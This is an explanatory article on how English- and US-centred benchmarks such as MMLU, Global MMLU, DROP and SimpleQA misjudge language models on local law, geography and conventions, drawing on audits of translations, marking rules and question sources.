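# How English-language benchmarks misjudge language models on local rules, geography and climate

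## What a benchmark score measures and what it can leave out

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a huge amount of text to reply to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The people who build, buy and study these models compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a marking rule that turns a model's replies into a score. Barth and Rehm point out in *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) that most established benchmarks centre on English. Some of the best known also draw heavily on American schooling and life. A user in Nairobi sees the same scores as a user in Chicago, even if hardly any of the questions concerned Kenyan law, places or weather.

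### How a benchmark works

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It breaks each one down into a phenomenon that the makers want to measure, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about what the result means. GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, aims to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its metric checks whether the model's answer equals the stored one. A high score supports the claim that a model reasons well only to the extent that those problems are a good sample of reasoning. Researchers use a term from psychological testing, construct validity, for how well a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

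In the review by Bean and colleagues, benchmark makers wrote new questions by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused older benchmarks for 42.6%, took material from human exams and other existing sources for 38.2%, and had language models generate some questions for 31.2%. Most benchmarks combine several of these sources. For 12.3%, the makers relied wholly on datasets that were easy to obtain. This convenience affects which places a benchmark covers, because an English-speaking team that uses the nearest exam paper will usually get one from an English-speaking country, with that country's law, history and units in it.

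Each question needs a gold answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. For exam questions, it usually comes from the exam's answer key. In a multiple-choice test, a program either reads the model's chosen option or compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The most common marking rule for both option letters and short answers is exact match, which gives a point only if the reply matches the gold answer character for character. In the review, 81.3% of benchmarks use it for at least part of their scoring.

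Such a rule doesn't work for longer replies, because two people can give the same correct advice in different words. Some makers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that marks other models' answers (17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks did so at least in part). The judge receives the question, the reply and either a gold answer or a rubric, a written set of criteria for each mark. One rubric in *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking, for example, tells the marker to look first for clues to the user's country, such as a currency or a mention of the NHS, Britain's health service. If there are none, the reply scores zero when it presents American regulators, dollar amounts or licences as the norm, unless it clearly labels them as American or tells the user to check local rules.

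A judge can also make mistakes, so *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 80 verdicts by its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found 92% agreement. This is reassuring, but 80 verdicts is a small sample. Changing the judge can also change the scores. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models behind its Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly, though the ranking stayed largely the same.

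Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index as an average of four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and a general one), each weighted 25%. The tests are primarily in English, and the firm measures multilingual performance separately. A buyer who sees a single number called "Intelligence Index" will easily take it for a measure of general ability.

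*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two meanings of an accuracy figure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither figure covers questions unlike those in the benchmark. If a benchmark contains nothing about Kenyan land law, no statistical treatment of its results can estimate how well a model would answer questions on that subject.

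The people who act on these figures include business decision-makers and procurement specialists, whom NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists among the users of evaluation reports. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people in academia, policy and industry. The interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy work often found the same benchmarks insufficient for deciding what to use in practice.

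### Four kinds of question

Whether a benchmark score carries over to another country depends on the kind of questions used. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of exam questions from 86 countries, sorts questions into four kinds.

A region-agnostic question has the same answer everywhere. If 3x + 5 = 20, then x is 5 in Lagos and in Lima. The answer to a region-conditional question changes from place to place. One example is the speed limit on a road through a town. Many of these questions are legal, and their answers depend on the jurisdiction, the area in which a given body of law applies. A region-anchored question concerns one place, but its answer is easy to find in many languages, including English. "What is the capital of Kenya?" is one such question. A region-embedded question also concerns one place, but its answer is found mainly in local sources.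 An example is which rhythm the drummers play at a particular village's harvest festival.

Romanou and colleagues count a question about the law of one named country as region-conditional, even though it has a single correct answer, because the same question asked in another country could have a different answer. Distinguishing region-anchored from region-embedded questions requires judging whether major English-language reference works reliably document the fact. Two annotators independently sorted the same 100 questions and agreed on 76, so the categories are usable but their boundaries are imprecise.

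The sorting matters because the four kinds differ in how well their results apply to other countries. A high algebra score on an American test is decent evidence that the model will do algebra well for a Kenyan user, provided it can handle the user's language. But correct answers about American speed limits are no evidence that the model will get Kenyan ones right, and it does harm if it applies the American figure in Kenya.

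### Three failures behind one wrong answer

EPFL's *Beyond translation*, an article from the Swiss university that led the work on the first INCLUDE benchmark, describes an imagined case in which someone asks a chatbot in Greek about local traffic regulations and gets an answer in fluent Greek based on British law. The model clearly knew the language, but the answer doesn't show whether it lacked the Greek rule or had learned it and assumed the wrong country. A weaker model might have misread the Greek question, and a marking program would give all three failures the same zero.

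Weak language skills and missing knowledge are the easier pair to tell apart. Romanou and colleagues pair each question with an English translation. If a model answers the English version correctly and the original wrongly, weak language skills are the likely cause. If it gets both wrong, it probably never learned the fact. This inference is imperfect because a model guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and a clumsy translation can spoil a question the model could otherwise have answered. Region-agnostic questions serve as a control, since missing local knowledge can't explain why a model does worse on algebra in Swahili than in English.

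Detecting a wrong assumption about place requires a different kind of test, one that doesn't name the country. A locale is a place together with the language, laws, units and customs that apply there, and a model's default locale is the one it assumes when the question names none. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that most regional benchmarks name the country in the question or the instructions, so the model never has to choose a locale. The instructions in INCLUDE-2.0 also name it. Asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, one model replied 911, which works in Mexico and the United States, but Spain's number is 112. Correct answers can also mislead. Mor-Lan and colleagues record Indonesia's legal drinking age as 21, the same as in the United States, so a model that replies 21 to a question in Indonesian may be applying either country's law.

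A developer's next step depends on why the model answered wrongly. If the model misreads Greek, more Greek training text may help. If it never learned the Greek rule, it needs Greek legal sources. If it has learned the rule but answered for Britain, it may only need to ask which country the user is in.

### Four ways a test misjudges a model for a region

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes a benchmark's source users, whose content and judgments go into it, from its target users, whose needs the score is meant to inform. When the two groups live in different places, four things can go wrong.

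A benchmark may leave out local content altogether, and translating it does not add any. Barth and Rehm note that MMLU, a widely translated set of English exam questions, contains questions that rely on US-specific knowledge of history and religion. These are still questions about America when they are translated into German or Polish. When local content is missing, the score gives a region's users no direct evidence of how well a model knows their own institutions, and the model could know them much better or much worse than the score suggests.

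A gold answer that is correct only in another place does more damage, because it rewards the wrong response. For example, if an American test question about the emergency number is translated into Spanish for use in Spain, the gold answer may still be 911. A model that correctly replies 112 then loses the point, while one that assumes the user is in America gains it. Developers who tune their models to raise the score will train them to make the same assumption.

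A scorer may mark a correct answer wrong because it is written in a local style. Nayeem and Rafiei tested this on DROP, a reading benchmark. They took answers that matched the gold answer, changed only the spelling, date format or time format without changing the meaning, and ran both versions through the official scorer. Exact match fell from 100.0% to 33.3%, and a score that gives partial credit for shared words fell to 77.2%. No model was tested, so these figures show how the scorer treats such variants, not that a model using British spelling would lose two thirds of its marks. The sample was also small, so the fall in exact match could be anywhere from 36 to 92 points. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid the problem because the model only has to pick an option.

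An average score can hide poor results on questions about one country. If those questions make up 2% of a test, a model whose accuracy on them drops from 80% to 30% loses only one point overall. Rankings based on averages can also hide differences between languages. Among the models that Romanou and colleagues tested in 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average across 91 languages when the questions were in their original language, but at least one other model scored higher in 36 of those languages, and in 8 of the 36 the difference was statistically significant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says in its guide that summary figures such as mean accuracy are useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on their own.

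### How a ranking can turn over

The mix of questions in a test can decide which model comes first. Suppose two models take a test in which 72% of the questions are region-agnostic and 28% are about the United States. If the makers replace the American questions with the same number about Kenya and change nothing else, the model that came second could now come first.

| Invented scores | Region-agnostic part (72%) | US part (28%) | Total with US part | Kenya part (28%) | Total with Kenya part |
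|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 90% | 82.8% | 50% | 71.6% |
| Model B | 83% | 78% | 81.6% | 65% | 78.0% |

Each total is a weighted average. With the American questions, model A scores 0.72 × 80 + 0.28 × 90 = 82.8, which puts it 1.2 points ahead of B. Replacing them with the Kenyan questions puts B ahead by 6.4 points. In both cases, B scores 3 points higher than A on the region-agnostic questions, which adds 0.72 × 3, or about 2.2 points, to B's total relative to A's. A therefore leads overall only if it beats B by more than 7.7 points on the regional questions (2.16 divided by 0.28). It beats B by 12 points on the American questions but trails by 15 on the Kenyan ones.

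If both models had lost 30 points going from American to Kenyan questions, A would have kept its 1.2-point lead. The order reverses in this example because the models lose unequal amounts, and we would need to measure real models to know whether they do too.

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on machine-translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.89 between the translated test and a set of Swedish university-entrance and professional exams, so roughly 19 in 20 pairs of models were in the same order on both. The five best models were also the same. Tau was only 0.51 between the translated test and questions about Swedish people and events,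 so about three in four pairs were in the same order.

Those results suggest that imported tests have some use. Even the Danish citizenship test, where about 95% of the questions call for culture-specific or regional knowledge, had an agreement of 0.82 with translated MMLU, perhaps because strong models tend to be strong at most things. The low Swedish figure is harder to interpret because the Swedish test was the only one with open answers instead of multiple choice, and Thellmann and colleagues could not separate the effect of the format from that of the local content. Even when two tests rank models in the same order, a model's score on one does not show how well it will do on the other. In the invented example, B is the better choice for Kenya but still gets 35% of the Kenyan questions wrong.

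## The MMLU exam questions and their translations

The translated test in that comparison began as MMLU, a set of English exam questions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure how much a model had learned from its training text in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, history and accounting. Students collected the 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use in graduate admissions, practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and questions written for readers of Oxford University Press books.

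Some of the subjects are explicitly about the United States, such as high-school US history and US foreign policy. In others the American content is less obvious. The accounting questions cover American commercial law, and the professional psychology questions come from practice material for the licensing exam for psychologists in the United States and Canada.

Every question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Its best subject was US foreign policy (69%) and its worst was college chemistry (26%). Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%, although they had to guess some of the figures behind this. The American material became a bigger problem when developers began using the same questions to test models in other languages.

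### How the translations spread

Translating an existing benchmark is cheap, and it makes languages easier to compare. If the Greek test has the same questions as the English one, a lower score in Greek can't be due to harder subject matter. The answer key carries over too, because the answer options stay in the same order. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) describes machine translation of English benchmarks, with or without human revision, as a widely used way to test models in other languages.

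In 2023, the makers of Okapi, a family of multilingual models, used ChatGPT to translate MMLU into more than two dozen languages. This is the most widely used translation. OpenAI later hired professional translators for a version in 14 languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) has a version in 42 languages, including the original English. Professionals translated or corrected the questions for 14 of these languages, and volunteers corrected some of the questions for another 11. The remaining 16 have only machine translations.

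Developers still report these scores in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives 94.0% on Global MMLU as a single average over all 42 languages. Three other Claude models scored between 89.0% and 93.6%. Artificial Analysis runs a shorter version itself, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads its *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* page with 93.2%. Both top scores are above the 2020 estimate for human experts, and scores this high make it hard to tell strong models apart.

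### Which questions depend on a place or culture

Singh and colleagues wanted to know how much of MMLU requires knowledge of a particular culture or region. They drew 50 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and had 200 annotators review them in English. Some of the annotators were paid professionals and others were volunteers. At least three people reviewed each question and decided whether a correct answer required any of the following:

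- cultural knowledge, such as a group's beliefs, customs or art
- geographic knowledge, such as a region's landmarks, weather, laws or units of measurement
- dialect knowledge, such as the British use of "boot" for the trunk of a car.

The reviewers also chose the relevant culture or region from a list. A tag counted if at least half of a question's reviewers applied it. Singh and colleagues call a question "culturally sensitive" if it has at least one of these tags and "culturally agnostic" if it has none.

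One of the culturally sensitive questions comes from the accounting exam. It asks when, under the sales article of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for American states, a seller implicitly promises that goods are fit for a buyer's particular purpose. One answer option requires only that the buyer has a particular purpose and the seller deals in such goods. But under the code, the seller must know what the buyer wants the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. A Polish translation of this question still tests American sales law, and a model could answer it correctly without knowing anything about the Polish civil code.

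A question from the statistics exam, by contrast, is about what happens when a factory's quality check fails to detect that a machine is making ball bearings of the wrong size. This question is culturally agnostic because its answer doesn't depend on the country.

Of the 2,850 questions, 792 (28%) were culturally sensitive. About two thirds of these needed geographic knowledge, sometimes along with cultural knowledge. North America and Europe together received 84.9% of the geographic tags (64.5% and 20.4%). Western culture received 86.5% of the cultural tags, Latin American culture 1.3% and African culture 1.1%. Of the questions on Western culture, 73.9% concerned the United States and 8% the United Kingdom. These percentages leave out questions with several regions or cultures. The United States received 89.6% of the North American tags, or roughly 58% of all geographic tags.

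The 28% covers questions that require knowledge of any culture, region or dialect, although the introduction to *Global MMLU* describes it as the share that require knowledge of Western cultures. It does not measure how many gold answers would be wrong in another country, because some of these questions have the same answer everywhere. The instructions to annotators treated philosophical concepts as cultural, including David Hume's account of practical reason and even logical fallacies. A question about Hume has the same answer in every country, and so does one about the American Constitution, because the question names the country. In the terms of INCLUDE-2.0, the culturally sensitive questions include region-agnostic, region-conditional and region-anchored ones, and probably a few region-embedded ones. Singh and colleagues did not count these types separately.

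The label was also harder to apply in some subjects than in others. Annotators disagreed most on moral scenarios, even though all 50 sampled questions in that subject count as culturally sensitive because they ask for a judgement by "moral standards in the US". The sample gives each subject equal weight, but the full test has 247 questions per subject on average and only about 100 in some, so its share of culturally sensitive questions may be higher or lower than 28%.

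If 28% of a test is culturally sensitive, a model that answers all the other questions correctly can get 21% of the sensitive ones wrong and still average 94%. Singh and colleagues therefore recommended reporting separate scores for the sensitive questions and the rest. Anthropic reports only the overall average. Separate scores would be of limited help, however, because a high score on the culturally sensitive questions would mostly be evidence of knowledge about the United States.

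### Why the rankings moved

Singh and colleagues also examined whether the culturally sensitive questions change how models rank. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. All of these date from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings are now out of date. For each language, the researchers ranked the models on all the annotated questions, then on each subset alone, and counted how many models changed places.

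On average, 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive subset and 3.4 on the agnostic one. Most moves were small, averaging a little over one place. The difference between the subsets varied a lot by language. In Japanese, nine models moved on the sensitive subset and none on the agnostic one, while in English four moved on each.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that models differ more in cultural knowledge than in other kinds, because the agnostic subset makes up 72% of the questions behind the ranking used for comparison. A ranking on 72% of a test will usually resemble the ranking on the whole test more closely than a ranking on the other 28% does.

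The sensitive subset is also smaller, so chance affects its scores more. The standard error of an accuracy score, which measures how far the score typically varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For a model that gets 60% right, this is 1.7 percentage points on 792 questions and 1.1 points on 2,058. Two models with nearly equal ability are therefore more likely to swap places on the sensitive subset, whatever the questions are about.

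The subjects differ too:

| Subject group | All annotated questions (2,850) | Culturally sensitive (792) | Culturally agnostic (2,058) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 33.3% | 2.9% | 45.0% |
| Humanities | 22.8% | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 21.1% | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Medical | 12.3% | 2.4% | 16.1% |
| Business | 7.0% | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Other | 3.5% | 8.1% | 1.8% |

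(The sensitive subset has 23 STEM questions. *Global MMLU* also gives the number as 30 in one passage, but only 23 fits the total of 792.)

A model that is good at mathematics and weak at history will drop in the rankings on the sensitive subset even if it knows as much about American culture as its rivals. Qwen2.5 7B fell three places on that subset in French, German and Spanish, which might reflect weaker cultural knowledge or a relative weakness in the humanities. Subject also seems to affect average scores. The large open models scored 66.8% on the sensitive questions and 61.6% on the agnostic ones, a gap that Singh and colleagues attribute to the harder science and medical questions in the agnostic subset.

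Global-MMLU-Lite allows a somewhat fairer comparison because it has 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally agnostic questions in each language, so neither half dominates the overall ranking. Singh and colleagues ranked seven models on it and concluded that rankings still changed more on the sensitive half, particularly in languages with little training text. But the results varied by language, with more models changing rank on the sensitive half in French, Spanish and Indonesian, and on the agnostic half in German, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. A model scoring 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

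Separating the effect of cultural knowledge from that of subject would require comparing equal numbers of culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions within the same subjects, preferably with many more questions. Until someone does this, the rank changes are weak evidence about cultural knowledge. The evidence that MMLU's local content is mostly American is much stronger, because it comes from reading the questions rather than from models' answers.

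### Errors that translation adds

The translations also have faults. Professionals checked Google's Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish translations for Global MMLU and edited an average of 38.5% of the questions. Some edits only made the wording more natural, so 38.5% is not an error rate.

In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) looked for errors in EU20, a collection of five English benchmarks, including MMLU, that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. They first checked whether the files were complete. Of the 280,840 translated questions in the MMLU test set, only 678 (0.24%) had missing content, such as an empty answer option. The numbering of the correct options matched the English original throughout.

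They then had three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large) mark errors in the translations, and counted an error only if at least two of the models marked it. At least two models found no error in 66.3% of the MMLU questions. Depending on the language, about 15% to 32% of the questions had a mistranslation or another error of accuracy. The models rated 81.9% of these errors as major, meaning that they impaired the sense of the text. If that proportion holds in each language, roughly 12% to 26% of the translated MMLU questions have a major error of this kind.

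Translation quality depended more on the type of question than on the language. In HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, only 19.3% of the translations were free of errors. The options are often sentence fragments, which are hard to translate on their own. ARC, a set of short school science questions, had the highest share of error-free translations, at 72.6%.

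These figures come from automated judges, and Thellmann and colleagues did not have people check them on a large scale. The judges may have marked as wrong some translations that a native speaker would accept, and a real error may not make the correct option harder to find. In the same study, a program that estimates translation quality without a human reference scored DeepL's unedited MMLU translations higher than the human-edited ones from Global MMLU in all five languages compared. Thellmann and colleagues suspect that DeepL's phrasing suits the program better. They recommend using automated checks to decide which questions people should review first, which seems sensible given these limits.

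Translation errors may not matter much for comparing models within one language, because every model is given the same faulty questions. They matter more for comparing languages, because a model's lower score in Latvian than in English could come from weak Latvian, poor translations or both. Even within a language, the translation can favour some models. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-translated Yoruba questions than on human-translated ones. They suggest that these models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine translations, which would make the less natural wording more familiar.

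### Why higher scores may not bring more local knowledge

Takase and Honda (2026) argue in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* that developers who judge their progress by translated tests may have little reason to train their models on more text from the places where people use them. They base this on a comparison of models trained with different amounts of Japanese.

Most developers don't publish the mix of languages in their training data, so Takase and Honda estimated it. They had each model generate 100,000 passages with no question or topic to start from, and identified the language of each passage. For Llama 2, whose makers published the mix, the estimated ranking of languages was close to the published one (a Kendall's tau of 0.77 to 0.80). The widely used open models they examined had a much larger share of English than Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that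 is about 40% English.

They then compared the models on two kinds of test in Japanese. One used translated questions, drawn from school mathematics problems and MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of a harder successor to MMLU. The other used questions about Japan. Scores on the translated tests rose with the total computation spent on training, regardless of language, while scores on the questions about Japan rose only with the computation spent on Japanese text. Both relationships were logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in computation raised a test's score by the same number of points.

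This can matter to a buyer choosing between Sarashina2.2-3B, a small model that its makers trained on a large amount of Japanese text, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is more than ten times its size.

| Test in Japanese | Sarashina2.2-3B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX (translated) | 30.2 | 61.2 |
| JAQKET (about Japan) | 68.2 | 49.9 |
| NIILCQA (about Japan) | 52.0 | 26.8 |
| Japanese-culture part of JMMLU | 81.9 | 84.3 |

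Qwen scores far higher than Sarashina on the translated exam, but Sarashina scores much higher on two of the three tests about Japan and only slightly lower on the third. The invented example with Kenyan questions showed the same kind of reversal. Someone choosing a model to answer questions about Japanese life could easily pick the wrong one by relying on the MMLU-ProX score.

Takase and Honda conclude that a developer who only wants a higher score on translated tests has limited incentive to add much non-English text. More training in English will raise the score anyway, and a model can often work through a mathematics problem in English even when the question is in another language. The model's knowledge of places that the English text rarely covers would then improve more slowly than its scores.

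The measurements only loosely support this argument. They cover one language and models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by 2026 standards. Different companies built the models in different ways, and the fitted lines explain only about 60% of the variation in scores. Takase and Honda did not study how developers decide what to train on, so the claim about incentives is an inference.

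Developers have other reasons to care about local knowledge, such as customer demand, and some measure it. Alongside Global MMLU, Anthropic reports results on MILU, a benchmark in English and ten Indian languages that tests culturally grounded knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, almost the same as its score on Global MMLU. Anthropic does not say how much Indian-language text it used in training, so we can't tell whether the MILU score came from more local text or from more training overall.

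## Audits of sources, units and marking rules

The reviewers of Global MMLU looked at what a person must know to answer a question. A test can also favour one place through its date formats and units, the websites its makers used to check answers, or the program that marks replies. Two audits from autumn 2026 examined these less visible features in well-known English tests.

### Spelling, dates and units

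Nayeem and Rafiei audited 11 text benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions). For each item, they joined the question, any passage, the answer options and the gold answer into one text, then used a program to search it for four types of convention.

| Convention | Counted as American-centred | Counted as other |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | color, center | colour, centre |
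| Date | April 21, 2025 | 21 April 2025 |
| Time | 6:30 pm | 18:30 |
| Units | miles, pounds, Fahrenheit | kilometres, kilograms, Celsius |

The program found spellings by matching whole words against a list, and found the other conventions by matching patterns. It counted an abbreviated unit only if it appeared with a quantity. Each match is a signal, and a benchmark's American share is the number of American-centred signals divided by the number of all signals. An item that gives a temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius adds to both the American-centred signals and the others.

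American-centred signals made up most of the signals in each of the 11 benchmarks, from 62.4% in MedQA to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. However, only 7.59% of TruthfulQA's items contained any signal, compared with 78.08% in DROP, the reading benchmark.

Spelling accounts for much of the American majority. When Nayeem and Rafiei excluded spelling, the American share stayed above half in eight benchmarks, including GSM8K (83.3%) and MMLU (66.9%). It fell to 47.3% in MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, 44.3% in MedQA and 22.5% in ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions.

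The questions behind those three low figures may still come from the United States, because American science lessons also use grams and degrees Celsius. A metric unit in a science question is therefore weak evidence of where the question was written. The program can also make the opposite error, because it counts "6:30 pm" as American-centred, though people in Britain, India and Australia often write times that way.

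The audit is therefore better evidence of writing habits than of local knowledge. A chemistry question that asks for the "color" of a solution has the same answer in Nairobi as in Chicago. But spelling and date order can directly affect a score when a program marks a reply by comparing its text with a gold answer.

### Marking a correct answer in another form

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is one of the benchmarks that programs mark in this way. Its passages come from Wikipedia, particularly history articles and summaries of National Football League games. Paid online workers in the United States wrote the questions, which usually require some counting, sorting or arithmetic.

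One DROP passage about the war in Croatia describes the capture of a village on 2 March 1992 and says that the Yugoslav army formed a battlegroup to counterattack the next day. The question asks for the date the army formed the battlegroup, and the gold answer is "3 March 1992". A model that replies "March 3, 1992" is right but gets no credit under exact match because the words are in a different order. DROP's other score, F1, gives credit for each shared word in any order, so the same reply gets full marks.

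In this example, which may not be from the experiment, the American form is marked wrong. Exact match accepts only the form used in the gold answer, so it doesn't favour American answers as such.

Nayeem and Rafiei began their marking experiment with 23 answers to DROP questions. They dropped 11 that did not get full credit from the official scorer because they were only part of a gold answer. The remaining 12 answers, to 11 questions, all scored 100% because of this selection. The researchers then changed the spelling in six answers and the date order in the other six, and ran the scorer again.

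Four of the 12 rewritten answers still matched exactly, which gives the 33.3% reported earlier. The rewritten dates kept their full F1 score, while the respelled answers lost an average of 45.7 points. For example, if the gold answer is "city center" and the reply is "city centre", one of the two words matches and F1 is 50%.

The experiment is so small that each pair changes the result by 8.3 percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty, Nayeem and Rafiei drew 11 questions at random from their 11, allowing repeats, and recalculated the fall in exact match, repeating the process 10,000 times. The fall varied with how many of the drawn questions had rewritten answers that lost credit. The range of 36 to 92 points given earlier covers the middle 95% of the results.

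Even this wide interval does not account for how often a model would write such an answer. In DROP's training questions, 66.1% of the answers are numbers and only 1.5% are dates. A model that wrote every date in the other order would therefore lose at most about 1.5 points of exact match on a similar set of questions. It would lose nothing on F1, the main score for DROP in EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks.

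The effect also depends on the marking rule. TruthfulQA's program compares each reply with lists of correct and incorrect answers and accepts replies that are more similar to a correct one. Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote 33 correct answers. Under two of the similarity measures they tried, the program accepted 97.0% of the answers before and after the changes. Under another, acceptance fell from 100% to 93.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

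There is better evidence that DROP's scorer can reject correct answers from real models, though for reasons unrelated to regional habits. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, added DROP to its public ranking, the *Open LLM Leaderboard*, and found that most models scored below 10 out of 100. When a model wrote "10" and then started a new line, the scorer failed to recognise the number. The test program also cut answers off at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12. Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

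### Source users and target users

A marking rule that suits a benchmark's source users, who produced its material, may not suit its target users, who rely on the score. DROP's source users include Wikipedia's editors and the American workers who wrote its questions. Its target users might be staff at a Kenyan newspaper who want a model to answer questions about match reports. They can't judge whether the score applies to their work just by knowing where the questions came from.

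To see how well benchmark makers document the two groups, Nayeem and Rafiei reviewed the papers, data descriptions and code for 16 resources, comprising the 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. Two reviewers scored each resource from 0 to 2 on six criteria. A resource got 0 if its makers did not document the matter, 1 if they mentioned it, and 2 if they implemented it in something a user can inspect, such as a data field or a scoring rule.

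| Criterion | Resources that mention it | Resources that put it into operation |
|---|---|---|
| Source users | 16 | 16 |
| Target users or setting | 16 | 0 |
| People who labelled the data | 9 | 0 |
| Local conventions | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of valid alternative answers | 12 | 11 |
| Origin of sources | 6 | 5 |

All 16 resources mention target users or a setting for the test, but none builds that information into the test itself. A medical benchmark could, for example, label each question with the countries whose treatment guidelines support its gold answer. A hospital in Nairobi could then calculate a model's score on the questions that apply in Kenya.

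The two reviewers disagreed on only one of their 96 scores, so the criteria seem easy to apply. But the criteria measure documentation, and a well-documented benchmark can still mark answers badly. DROP received the full 2 points for how it handles alternative answers because its scoring rules are public, yet those rules rejected most of the rewritten answers in the experiment.

### SimpleQA and its Colombian questions

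In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) examined who supplies the content of two other prominent tests, SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena. OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024 to measure how accurately models answer short factual questions. Each of its 4,326 questions must have a single, indisputable answer that does not change over time.

That requirement makes marking easier, but it excludes questions whose answers depend on the region unless they name a country. Even a question that names a country may go out of date when the law changes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer set of questions with a similar restriction. Each asks for a single fact that is either stable or tied to a date, and Wikipedia must support the answer, which excludes facts recorded only in local sources.

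SimpleQA's question writers gave links to the sources they used. Zahra and colleagues classified 15,401 of these links and found that 39.6% led to English Wikipedia, 59.4% to other English-language sources and 1.0% to Wikipedia in other languages. They conclude that every question requires checking in English-language records.

The links don't support such a strong claim, because they show only where the writers looked, not where else the answer can be found. One SimpleQA question is about the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, which French or Arabic sources may well give too. The three shares also add up to 100%, which would mean that none of the 15,401 links leads to a foreign-language newspaper or government website. That seems unlikely, so the classification may have counted some foreign-language pages as English.

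Zahra and colleagues counted 362 questions about the Global South, a term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These make up 8.4% of the benchmark, but the share drops to 5.4% without the 128 questions about Colombia. Of the Colombian questions, 117 ask when a municipality was founded. Those 117 questions account for 2.7% of the whole benchmark, and a model could learn all the answers without knowing any Colombian law.

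Zahra and colleagues trace the cluster to one contributor. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had already reported 119 such questions in their paper *SimpleQA Verified*. They say only that similar questions often seem to come from the same person, and note that OpenAI released no identifiers for the question writers. A single contributor is a plausible inference, but unconfirmed.

Haas and colleagues built a cleaner version of the benchmark with 1,000 questions. They first removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, which cut the set from 4,326 to 2,664. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 55.1 to 54.4. Because they tended to keep the harder questions, this change doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, but it suggests that a cluster of this kind distorts a count of countries much more than it distorts a model's overall score.

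### English prompts in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no gold answers. Users write their own prompts, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena then ranks the models from these votes.

Zahra and colleagues drew 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversation logs released in 2023, and found that 76.3% of the prompts were in English. Another 1.8% were in Chinese, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. For comparison, they put the English-language share of the world's internet users at 25.9%. They attribute this estimate to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but the only source for it in their reference list is the website Internet World Stats.

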